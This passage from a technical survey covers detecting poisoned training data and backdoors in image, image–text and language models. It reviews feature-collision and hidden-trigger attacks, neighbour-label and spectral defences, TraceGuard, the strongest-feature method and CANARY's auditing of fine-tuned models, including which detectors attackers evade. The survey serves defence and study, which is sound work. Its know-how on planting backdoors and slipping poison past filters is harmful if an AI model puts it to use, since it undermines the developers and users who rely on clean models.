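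To check whether the cake worked as a trigger, they searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match any image to the cake caption. The pattern succeeded on 92.4% of ImageNet test images with their own model. A pattern found the same way succeeded on 98.9% with a public model from the open-source project OpenCLIP, trained on the larger CC12M collection.

A search like this can produce a working pattern even without a backdoor, so the researchers repeated it with "great white shark" as the target. The patterns from two attempts worked on only 45.4% and 13.1% of images. The comparison is not quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake, while the shark searches started from random values. Even so, the result makes an accidental backdoor plausible, so a high score does not prove an attack.

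### Correctly labelled images with the wrong neighbours

Clean-label poisoning can produce another pattern when the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image. Suppose the target is a certain photograph of a plane, and the attacker wants the model to call it a frog. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker starts from a frog photograph $x_b$ and looks for an altered version

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_t) \rVert^2 + \lVert x - x_b \rVert^2$$

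where $x_t$ is the plane and $\phi$ gives an image's vector in a late layer. The first term pulls the vector towards the plane's, and the second keeps the picture looking like the original frog. A person would correctly label the result "frog". Training on several such frogs moves the boundary between the two categories until the plane falls on the frog side.

The altered frogs now lie among planes, and *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses this to find them. The method finds each training image's $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's representation. If the image's label differs from the most common label among those neighbours, the method removes the image before training.

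The choice of $k$ depends on the number of poisoned images, $n$. If $k$ is small, an altered frog's neighbours may mostly be other altered frogs with the same label. If $k$ is more than $2n$, the other poisoned images can't make up half of the neighbours. The developer doesn't know $n$ but can choose a large $k$. In the feature-collision test, $n$ was 50 and $k$ was 5,000, so at most 49 of the neighbours were poisoned.

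Peri and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 against 16 feature-collision attacks of 50 images each. They also tested it against 102 convex-polytope attacks of five images each, which surround the target's vector instead of matching it. The table compares the neighbour-label check with three simpler rules.

| Rule | Feature collision: poison removed | Clean images removed | Convex polytope: poison removed | Clean images removed |
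|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' labels | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from the category's mean | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

None of the attacks worked after the neighbour-label check. The check is hard to evade because the alteration that makes a frog image useful for the attack also moves its representation among those of planes.

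The defence had an advantage in the tests because the networks that supplied the vectors had first been trained on clean data. The method also depends on the poisoned examples' vectors moving towards another category. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker may add a patch to photographs of bananas and keep the correct label. If the patch doesn't affect the encoder's output, the photographs' vectors stay among those of other bananas, and the check misses them.

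### Unfamiliar and altered texts

Text classifiers face similar problems in use. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) compared texts from a different source than the training data with texts that an attacker had altered. They used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on long film reviews (IMDB), short film reviews (SST-2) or news articles (AG-News). The out-of-distribution texts came from the other collections or from restaurant reviews. Four attack programs created the adversarial texts by replacing words with synonyms until the classifier's prediction changed, usually altering fewer than a quarter of the words.

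Word counts did not reliably detect either adversarial or foreign texts. Chiang and Lee compared each text's TF-IDF vector with the average vector of the training texts. Adversarial texts looked almost the same as clean ones because most of their words had not changed. Foreign texts usually stood out, but long film reviews were closer to the average news article than other news articles were, and short film reviews were very hard to tell apart from news articles.

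For each of the classifier's 12 layers, they then scored new texts by the Mahalanobis distance between their hidden states and the closest class, using one covariance matrix shared by all classes.

Foreign texts were already distinguishable in the first layer and were easiest to detect in the second, where the AUROC was at least about 85 for every pair of collections. In some cases they became harder to distinguish in later layers. Adversarial texts were almost indistinguishable from clean ones until about the tenth layer. In the last layer, the AUROC was at least 80 for the TextFooler and PWWS attacks and at least 70 for BAE.

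This difference makes sense if early layers mainly reflect vocabulary and style, while later layers reflect the decision the attacker is trying to change. A developer who checks only an early layer will therefore miss adversarial texts, however good the scoring rule is.

The classifier's confidence was an even simpler sign of an adversarial text. Clean texts usually received a probability close to 1 for one class, while adversarial texts often received much less. Flagging texts with low probabilities gave an AUROC between 75 and 98, depending on the attack and the collection. This is probably because these attacks stop as soon as the answer changes, which leaves the text close to the boundary between classes. An attacker who kept replacing words until the classifier was confident might avoid detection.

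Confidence did not consistently detect foreign texts, because the classifiers sometimes assigned them high confidence. Chiang and Lee therefore use the second layer to remove foreign texts, then use confidence to find adversarial texts among the rest. The second layer separated foreign texts from all others with an average AUROC between 86 and 100. Chiang and Lee report the confidence results on the assumption that this first step removed every foreign text, so those results are somewhat optimistic for the whole procedure.

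### Adversarial images

Adversarial images usually look unchanged to a person, and attacks that people don't notice tend to move an image's vector only slightly in a general image encoder. Moayeri and Feizi measured this in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* with SimCLR, a contrastive encoder trained on ImageNet without labels. Over seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the correlation between how far an attack moved an image's vector and how often people noticed the change was 0.85. The ordinary differences between photographs may therefore easily hide an unnoticed attack from a distance rule.

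Labelled examples help because a linear classifier can learn which directions the attacks change. With the encoder frozen, five clean and five adversarial images were enough to detect one common attack on house-number photographs with over 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, with eight kinds of attack and five examples of each, accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Moayeri and Feizi also applied the method to poisoned training images. Two detectors, each trained on ten poisoned images from a different attack, cut the average success rate of five attacks from 21.8% to 9.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1%. The improvement is useful but modest, and the developer needs some poisoned examples to train the detectors.

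### Training the encoder on the suspect data

An encoder trained on the suspect data and labels may amplify the trigger. Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, illustrate this with a linear classifier, which gives an image $x$ the score $w_c \cdot x$ for each class $c$. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger $\Delta$ to an image of class $s$ and labels it $t$. Suppose also that training succeeds, so that the correct label wins by at least $\tau$ for the original image and the planted label wins by at least $\tau$ for the altered one:

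$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \ge \tau, \qquad (w_t - w_s)\cdot(x+\Delta) \ge \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels $x$ and leaves

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot\Delta \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger alone must therefore favour the planted label by at least $2\tau$, while the whole original image needs to favour its own label by only $\tau$. The classifier has to learn this strong response to the trigger because the poisoned examples are mislabelled. An encoder trained without labels does not have to respond strongly to a small trigger, so a plane with a trigger should stay close to other planes.

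Plots by Huang, Li and colleagues fit this reasoning. When they trained a model on the same poisoned images without labels, the backdoored images no longer formed a separate cluster and lay beside clean images of their true category. Searching for a separate cluster would miss these images, but a plane labelled "bird" would be surrounded by images labelled "plane".

Wang and colleagues clean a dataset by training SimCLR on the suspect images without labels, then removing every image whose label differs from the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours. They set $k$ to half the number of images per category. With 1,000 backdoored images in CIFAR-10, the method removed 96.8% of them and 11% of the clean images.

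The attack still succeeded 68.9% of the time with the 32 backdoored images that remained. Wang and colleagues therefore put some of the rejected images back, relabelled to match their neighbours, choosing those whose neighbours' labels agreed most. From these images the model learned to classify a plane with the trigger as a plane, and the success rate fell to 4.2%.

The table compares the attack's success rate after this method with the rates after activation clustering and the spectral method. Those two methods used a classifier trained on the suspect labels, and the experimenters supplied them with the label the attacker had chosen.

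| Trigger | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral method | Neighbours' labels, with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stamped pattern | 98.4% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Blended patch | 99.9% | 1.7% | 49.9% | 4.2% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 99.9% | 100% | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 67.6% | 68.9% | 63.5% | 3.6% |

The methods that used the suspect labels worked on the stamped pattern but failed when the trigger covered the whole image. According to Wang and colleagues, the classifier can place images with such a trigger close to clean images of the target category, so amplification does not guarantee that backdoored images form a separate cluster.

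Training the encoder without labels isn't sufficient either, because the neighbours' labels are informative only if the encoder groups images by content. When Wang and colleagues replaced SimCLR with an autoencoder, the check removed 94.7% of the backdoored images but also 78% of the clean ones.

Attackers can also poison training that uses no labels. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack on the encoder MoCo v2 with Rottweilers as the target. The backdoored encoder placed pictures with the trigger close to the Rottweilers, whatever they showed, while a clean encoder spread them almost evenly. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* also reports that images with the trigger were mixed in with the target category. If such images carry the target label, it will look correct because their neighbours share it.

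### Using an independent encoder

An encoder trained on other data doesn't learn the backdoor from the suspect data, but it may barely respond to the trigger. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TraceGuard* with a frozen CLIP model and five attacks on image–text data. They scored each example by the density of its neighbourhood and set the threshold to flag 5% of clean examples. A score based on both images and texts caught at most 7% of the poisoned examples in each attack. A score based on images alone caught 75% in one attack, which takes its images from a single visual neighbourhood, and at most 7% in the others.

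They also ran the detector of Huang and colleagues on 19 attack set-ups, where it removed an average of only 7.4% of the poisoned examples and 3.8% of the clean ones. For the patch trigger, on which Huang and colleagues reported almost perfect detection, it removed 4.8% of the poisoned examples and 5.0% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance. The difference may come from the encoder, if it had not trained on the poisoned pairs, or from the much smaller collection of 100,000 pairs.

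TraceGuard instead compares the neighbours of an image with the neighbours of its text. One of its six measures is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} t_i \cdot t_j$$

where $N_k(i)$ contains the $k$ images most similar to image $i$, and $t_i$ and $t_j$ are text vectors scaled to length 1. A dog photograph with a caption about a banana scores low, because similar photographs have captions about dogs. This extends the neighbour-label check to captions. Other measures pick out phrases that recur across the collection, since an attacker usually has to repeat a message to teach it to the model.

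TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average and 5.4% of the clean ones, but its results depended heavily on the encoder. Switching from CLIP's ResNet-50 to its ViT-B/16 lowered the share of poisoned examples it found from 100% to 1% for one attack and raised it from 0% to 99.6% for another. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 20% of the examples in collections that contained no poison. In one attack it removed 91% of the poisoned examples, yet the retrained model still did what the attacker wanted 94% of the time.

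A developer who doesn't know the attack therefore can't safely rely on a single encoder. An encoder trained on the suspect labels can reveal a trigger that an independent encoder ignores, but one that ignores the trigger can reveal that the label is wrong. The table lists the main kinds of change, with the pattern to expect and a suitable detector for each.

| Type of change | Expected geometry | Suitable detector | Evidence |
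|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger with a wrong label, encoder trained on the suspect labels | A tight second cluster within the label | Activation clustering or spectral score | Wang and colleagues found that both stopped a stamped pattern and failed on whole-image triggers |
| Trigger with a wrong label, encoder trained without labels | Close to the true category, among other labels | Neighbours' labels | Wang and colleagues removed 96.8% of backdoored and 11% of clean images |
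| Trigger in image–text pairs, CLIP trained on the suspect data | Few close neighbours | Distance to the $k$-th neighbour, or SLOF | Huang and colleagues report an AUROC above 96 with ResNet-50, but as low as 69 with ViT-B/16 |
| Plausible image–text poison, independent encoder | Ordinary density, but image and text have different neighbours | Comparison of the two neighbourhoods | Li, Xiao and colleagues removed 98.4% of poisoned and 5.4% of clean examples, with large differences between encoders |
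| Clean-label poison aimed at one image | Close to an image of another category | Neighbours' labels | Peri and colleagues removed 1,309 of 1,310 poisoned images |
| Text from a foreign source | Far from the training texts from the first layer on | Mahalanobis distance in an early layer | Chiang and Lee report an AUROC of 86 to 100 |
| Text with replaced synonyms | Normal until the last layers, then close to a class boundary | Low classifier confidence | Chiang and Lee report an AUROC of 75 to 98 |
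| Adversarial image | A small shift in particular directions | Linear classifier with a few labelled examples | Moayeri and Feizi report 68.5% accuracy on ImageNet with five examples per attack |

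## When do poisoned examples look normal in the representation?

Poisoned examples look normal when their vectors lie among those of clean examples with the same label, or when clean examples also have the feature that serves as the trigger. In the second case, the data alone may not show whether anyone planted the trigger. Detectors that look for unusual vectors miss some attacks completely and also flag clean examples that are rare.

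### Planted features and natural ones

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. Suppose that many cats in a photo collection wear hats and few other animals do. A classifier trained on the collection will lean towards "cat" whenever a picture contains a hat. The owners may have dressed up their cats, or an attacker may have added the hats. If the images and labels are identical in both cases, a detector that uses only the dataset must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one.

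They demonstrated this on ImageNet with hats as the trigger. The cat photographs kept their correct labels, and after training, a hat in another picture shifted the prediction towards "cat". Other triggers arise without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. The birthday cakes in CC3M may be another natural trigger.

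Their formal definition of a backdoor does not mention unusual vectors either. An attacker replaces a small part of a clean training set $S$ with poisoned examples $P$ and leaves the rest, $S_C$, unchanged. Let $\mathrm{Perf}(A \to B)$ be the average margin on the examples in $B$ of a model trained on $A$, where the margin is the score of the example's label minus the highest score of any other label. Let $\tau$ add the trigger to an example and give it the label that the attacker wants. For a set $S'$ of new examples, the attack succeeds if

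$$\mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to \tau(S')) \text{ is large} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to S') \approx \mathrm{Perf}(S \to S')$$

For the attack to work, the model must give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present and behave as usual otherwise. The attack can meet both conditions wherever the poisoned examples' vectors lie.

Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with examples rather than a proof. The argument also applies only to what a developer can learn from the data alone. A record of who contributed each image, or a trusted set of cat photographs without hats, could show whether an attacker added the hats. Some developers may not need to know, since a model that mistakes hats for cats is unreliable either way.

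*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that filtering out backdoored examples and learning a classifier that resists every possible backdoor are nearly equivalent statistically. A solution to one largely solves the other, so training a more robust model does not avoid the difficulty of detecting poisoned examples.

Having examples of the trigger helps a developer a great deal. Every backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs trigger it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers rules that reach the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training installs such a rule, the training procedure has learned it from those examples, so a developer with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover it. In tests on four language models, the attacker's models followed one kind of secret rule with 86 to 94% accuracy,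 and the developer's reconstructions reached 85 to 93%. With a rule that is hard to learn, both stayed at about 50%. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

### The strongest feature in the data

Since a detector has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues replace latent separability with the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears". For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly $k$ others that have it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

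$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature, because each new photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Sky and grass are weak ones.

Suppose that $p$ training examples contain the trigger $\phi_p$, and that many models each train on a random share $\alpha$ of the data. The assumption is that for some gap $\delta > 0$,

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

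for every other feature $\phi$ that exactly $p$ examples have. The justification is that a working backdoor needs a low margin without poisoned examples and a high one with all $p$, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere in between. But this does not guarantee a steep rise at $\alpha p$ in particular, or a steeper one than for any natural feature.

To use the assumption, a developer must measure the strength of features that nobody has named. Khaddaj and colleagues do this with datamodels, which predict the margin on an example $z$ by adding up one weight $w_{z,i}$ for each training example $i$ that the model trained on. Adding an example with the feature while keeping the training set the same size means taking out an example without it. The expected change in the margin is therefore the average weight of examples with the feature minus the average weight of the rest:

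$$s_\phi(\alpha p) \approx \frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in \Phi} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin \Phi} w_{z,i}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of the $p$ examples with the feature, and $n$ is the size of the dataset. If the assumption holds, the poisoned examples are the group whose members most increase one another's margins. The method looks for them in five steps:

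1. Train 100,000 networks on random halves of the data, and record the margin on every example each time.
2. Fit the weights $w_{z,i}$.
3. Pick a random group of examples and keep swapping members for non-members, always making the swap that most increases the group's strength, until no swap helps. Do this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120.
4. Score each example by how often it ends up in the final groups, giving a group of size $k$ a weight of $1/k$.
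5. Remove the 10% of examples with the highest scores and train a new model.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that an exact search would find precisely the poisoned examples if $\delta$ is large enough compared with the datamodels' error. This condition is hard to meet because the "other features" include any group made up of all but one of the poisoned examples plus one clean example. Such a group is almost as strong as the trigger, so $\delta$ can only be tiny. The exact search is also too slow to run, so the method uses swaps instead.

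### Results on eight attacks

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks. The table gives each attack's success rate after the defence and retraining. It has no SPECTRE results for two of the attacks. Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Labels of the poison, share of data | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral method | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
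|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1.5% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Wrong, 5% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | – | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Wrong, 1.5% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 10.4% | 55.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Wrong, 5% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.9% | – | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Correct, 1.5% | 15.7% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Correct, 5% | 58.6% | 45.4% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Correct, 5% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
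| Correct, 10% | 50.6% | 44.8% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The strongest-feature method stopped every attack almost completely, but ISPL did slightly better on the first six, so the new assumption clearly helped only on the last two. The strongest-feature method also reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, while ISPL reduced it by less than one point. Training the 100,000 small networks took about a day on 16 graphics processors for each attack, which rules the method out for large models.

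The poor results for SPECTRE contrast with those of Hayase and colleagues, who used it to remove nearly all the poisoned examples in most of their tests. The two sets of tests used different attacks and networks, so neither predicts how well SPECTRE would do on a new dataset.

### A different assumption, not a weaker one

The strongest-feature assumption at first failed on the second attack in the table. The estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of only 60.9, compared with at least 97 for the other seven attacks. About 2,500 images were poisoned, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250, enough for the networks to learn the trigger so well that another poisoned image changed nothing. Training on random 30% subsets instead of halves raised the AUROC to 99.3. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the failure because they knew which images were poisoned,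 which a developer would not know.

Latent separability can hold even when the trigger is not the strongest feature, so assuming that the trigger is strongest is not a weaker assumption. A trigger can put poisoned images in a distinct cluster while a natural feature, such as a rare dog breed, has a stronger effect on the model. The strongest-feature method would then remove the dog images first. Every unpoisoned dataset also has a strongest feature, so a developer who always removes the top 10% of examples will delete clean ones when there is no attack.

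The new assumption has the advantage of being tied to the attack's success. An attacker can hide poisoned vectors among clean ones and still have a working backdoor, but making the trigger a weak feature tends to weaken the backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues add that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to flag the planted trigger first. This argument is little help to a developer who needs to remove the planted trigger.

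### Attacks that the detectors missed

Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who knows a defence relies on latent separability can design an attack that violates that assumption. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, measured one such failure with poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. They ran the spectral method on ten pairs of ImageNet categories and specified which category in each pair was poisoned. Each poisoned category had 900 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method flagged 135. It found none of the poisoned images in eight pairs, 55 in one and 8 in the other.

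Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images per pair. The chance of catching none in a given pair would be less than one in ten million, yet the method caught none in eight pairs. The poisoned images must therefore have been more typical than the clean ones in the direction the method examined. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of separation between the two groups. Another likely reason is that they trained only the network's last layer on the suspect data, so the earlier layers could not learn to amplify the trigger.

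Text filters also did badly in a September 2026 test of poison meant to make a language model reveal other contributors' training questions. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 clean ones and ran three text anomaly detectors on the instructions, the responses and both together. Each detector flagged the most anomalous 2%, which gave it an advantage because that matches the true share of poison.

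The best of the nine set-ups, a detector called CVDD applied to the responses, reached an F1 score of 0.378. It caught 38.8% of the poisoned records, and 36.9% of the records it flagged were poisoned. The next best score was 0.139. Five set-ups found no poisoned records, including two of the three that used DATE, which did so well on spam. A language model that judged the quality of each record scored 0.024, barely above the 0.02 expected from flagging 2% of records at random. Furukawa and Oprea explain these results by noting that the poisoned records resemble ordinary, relevant questions and answers. None of the filters examined the fine-tuned model itself.

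Even common attacks are harder to detect when some classes are much larger than others. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten attacks on versions of CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size. The spectral method caught 43% of the poison on average when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, and 24% when it was 100 times the size. For BadNets, which stamps a simple pattern on images, the figure fell from 55.6% to 29.7%. According to Lin and colleagues, large classes dominate the statistics that such detectors use, and small classes give noisy estimates.

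Their alternative, RPP, adds random noise to one image at a time and measures how much the predicted probabilities change, on the assumption that a trigger keeps the prediction stable. RPP caught 91% of the poison at the smaller imbalance and 71% at the larger. At the larger imbalance it also flagged 13% of clean images on average, although in theory it should flag at most about 6%. That limit depends on the inspected images behaving like the clean images used to set the threshold. They may not, because the network has trained on the inspected images and may give unusually stable predictions for them.

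### Combining tests that fail on different attacks

Defenders can reply that a detector can be useful without stopping every attack. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight existing detectors on up to twelve attacks and three image datasets. On each dataset, every detector missed more than a fifth of the poisoned examples in at least one attack, but most detectors caught nearly all of them in several others.

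Different detection methods often fail on different attacks. SPECTRE looks for unusual directions in the vectors. Confusion training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images during training, so that the network cannot easily fit the clean data but can still fit the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, each method caught at least 80% of the poison in ten of the twelve attacks. The table gives the share caught in the four attacks where one of them fell below 80%.

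| Attack | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|
| BPP | 98.0% | 0% |
| Adap-Blend | 83.4% | 0% |
| WaNet | 53.6% | 96.8% |
| COMBAT | 37.5% | 90.8% |

Across 30 combinations of attack and dataset, SPECTRE caught at least 80% of the poisoned examples in 19, confusion training did so in 23, and at least one of the two did so in 28. Running both also combines their false alarms, which add up to as much as 6% of clean CIFAR-10 images on average. The experimenters helped SPECTRE in this comparison by giving it the poisoned class and the number of poisoned images. Even when a method catches 80% of the poisoned examples, enough may remain for the backdoor to work.

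Anti-Backdoor Learning uses training loss, which also does not require poisoned and clean examples to have separate vectors. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) deliberately trains a strongly backdoored model to make the difference in loss clearer, though some clean examples can have losses similar to poisoned ones.

Yang and colleagues also show that poisoned examples can look normal by one measure and stand out by another. Their own method, SCR, uses 30 trusted images per class. It approximates each suspect image's vector $h$ by a weighted average of the trusted vectors $h_j$ from the same class, and keeps the difference:

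$$r = h - \sum_j a_j h_j, \qquad a_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j a_j = 1$$

The program chooses the weights $a_j$ separately for each image, then looks for a direction that many of the differences in a class share. In one clean-label attack, the original vectors of clean and poisoned images overlapped, but the differences separated them much more clearly. SCR caught over 99.5% of the poison on average on each dataset. When the program scored images by the length of $r$ instead of the shared direction, the average detection rate fell to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100. Many poisoned images were therefore not unusually far from the trusted ones.

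SCR adds information that the indistinguishability argument leaves out, namely the trusted images. It also assumes that the attacker targets only one class.

Even imperfect detection can force an attacker to poison more data. In one test by Lin and colleagues, an attacker who adapted to RPP had to poison 10% of the data to keep the backdoor working more than 90% of the time. RPP still caught 99.7% of the poison when the classes were equal in size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. Few attackers could afford to poison 10% of a web-scale dataset.

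### Rare clean examples that look poisoned

A rare dialect or an unusual pose can produce the same pattern as poison. The spectral method, for instance, responds to any small group whose mean vector differs from the rest of its class, whether or not anyone planted it. Deleting such groups can make the model worse. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features that matter for accuracy on new data occur in only a few training examples.

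Studies of poison detectors usually report one false positive rate for all clean data, which can hide a much higher rate in a small group. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 clean texts are in a minority dialect, a filter that removes 60% of the dialect texts and 1.4% of the others has an overall false positive rate of only about 2%.

*Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) measured what share of the clean examples removed by mistake were difficult, meaning among the hardest fifth. If clean examples were removed at random, this share would be about a fifth at most. It was 53.3% when 5% of the data was corrupted and 73.8% when 10% was, but fell to 0.12% at 40% corruption. The measure of difficulty was related to the cleaning method's own score, so some excess over a fifth was to be expected. Difficult examples also do not necessarily come from a minority group.

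Audits of data-quality filters give more direct evidence about groups of people, though these filters were not built to find poison. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a filter that uses CLIP embeddings to select image–text pairs for training. The filter excluded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the block list used to clean C4, a large collection of web text, disproportionately removes African American Language. A block list matches words instead of using a representation, so switching to embeddings changes how the bias arises but does not necessarily remove it.

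Such audits can also go wrong. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026), a filter for images of construction workers appeared to reject one group of poses more often than others. A check for noisy labels cast doubt on this result, but other measurements supported it.

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) warns that its detector, which tracks each example's loss during training, may flag more examples from minority classes because their losses are less stable.

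False alarms can also depend on chance. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) trained networks on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images from five random starting points. Clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in two runs and none in the other three. On chest X-rays, it raised no false alarms and caught at least 466 of 471 poisoned images in every run. A developer could therefore repeat the training and distrust alarms that appear in only some runs.

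Checking whole classes before individual examples also helps. SCR removes images only from classes where the shared deviation is far stronger than in the other classes. It flagged nothing in the three unpoisoned datasets. Without this step, its false positive rate on poisoned data rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%. After filtering and retraining, accuracy on the attacked class was within one percentage point of that of a model trained on the original clean data, or better. Yang and colleagues did not report accuracy for smaller groups within that class, which are most likely to share a deviation for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

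## Can a language model's hidden states reveal that its training data was tampered with?

Hidden states can sometimes reveal tampering if the auditor has a trusted model to compare with. Differences in hidden states can show that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) changed a model in an unusual way, or show which prompts might bring out a hidden behaviour. But harmless fine-tuning changes hidden states too, and in a test on 108 poisoned models, comparing the models' outputs located the poison far more often than comparing their hidden states.

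### Checking an example, a prompt or a model

An auditor may want to know whether a training example is poisoned, whether a prompt triggers a backdoor, or whether a model was trained on poisoned data. These questions are easy to confuse, but they require different comparisons.

A detector checks a training example by comparing the example's vector with those of other training examples. Spectral signatures and activation clustering work this way, as do the embedding filters that missed most of the poisoned fine-tuning records in Furukawa and Oprea's test. These methods require the training data, which people who download a model rarely have.

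A detector checks a prompt by comparing the hidden states the prompt produces with those of ordinary prompts, or with those the same prompt produces in another model. This is similar to OOD detection with language encoders, and a harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject can also look unusual.

An auditor can check a whole model by comparing its hidden states with those of another model, usually the one it was fine-tuned from, on the same prompts. The auditor doesn't need the training data or the trigger, but the method works only if the poisoning also changed the hidden states on prompts without the trigger.

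Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, which tests an auditor who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, clean model or trigger. Three methods that search for effective prompts found general jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests) but never the planted trigger. Trying about 24,000 tokens one by one found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the experimenters had put it on the list. Most of the hidden-state methods below assume the auditor has more help than this.

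### A model before and after fine-tuning

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. For each prompt, it takes the hidden state at the last token in a middle layer of both models and subtracts one from the other. The difference mixes changes in content with changes in style, so CANARY separates them with a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder computes a number for each direction and keeps only the largest. Its decoder then adds the corresponding directions to reconstruct the hidden state. Since few directions are active at a time, many correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a writing style. Researchers call these directions features.

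If $\Delta h(x)$ is the difference between the two hidden states for a prompt $x$, the score is

$$S(x) = \big\lVert \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{mask}(\mathrm{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))\big) \big\rVert^2$$

where Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder, and the mask sets to zero the features that mainly reflect style and formatting. The auditor averages the score over 10 to 30 prompts and compares it with the average for a fine-tuned model known to be clean.

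Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on medical advice of which 1 to 20% was harmful. CANARY detected the tampering with an AUROC of 1.000 at every rate. Harmful answers appeared in the generated text only when at least 7.5% of the advice was harmful, even with a technique that exaggerates the differences between the original and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so CANARY does not flag every kind of fine-tuning. Setting a few of the affected features to zero cut harmful answers from 70% to 10%.

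Parekh calls this form of anomaly detection "zero-label" because it needs no harmful examples. It still needs the original model and a version fine-tuned on clean data. The test prompts also came from the same domain as the poisoned data, and an auditor who didn't know that domain would have to guess it.

The results also don't show that hidden states reveal more than output probabilities. In a separate test on individual prompts, CANARY and the divergence between the two models' output probabilities both scored 0.96 at picking out harmful prompts. The test on whole models compared CANARY only with generated text.

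Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share of poison does not fit the main result either. It is

$$r^* = \Phi^{-1}(A)\,\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2}}{c}$$

where $A$ is the desired AUROC, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $c$ is the rise in the score per unit of contamination. With the published values, $\sigma = 0.59$ and $c \approx 25$, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.62 at 1% contamination, not 1.000. It also assumes that the score rises in proportion to the contamination. Yet the gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.3 standard deviations at 1% and only 3.7 at 20%. The effect may level off below 1%, or the contaminated and clean models may have differed in something besides the amount of harmful advice.

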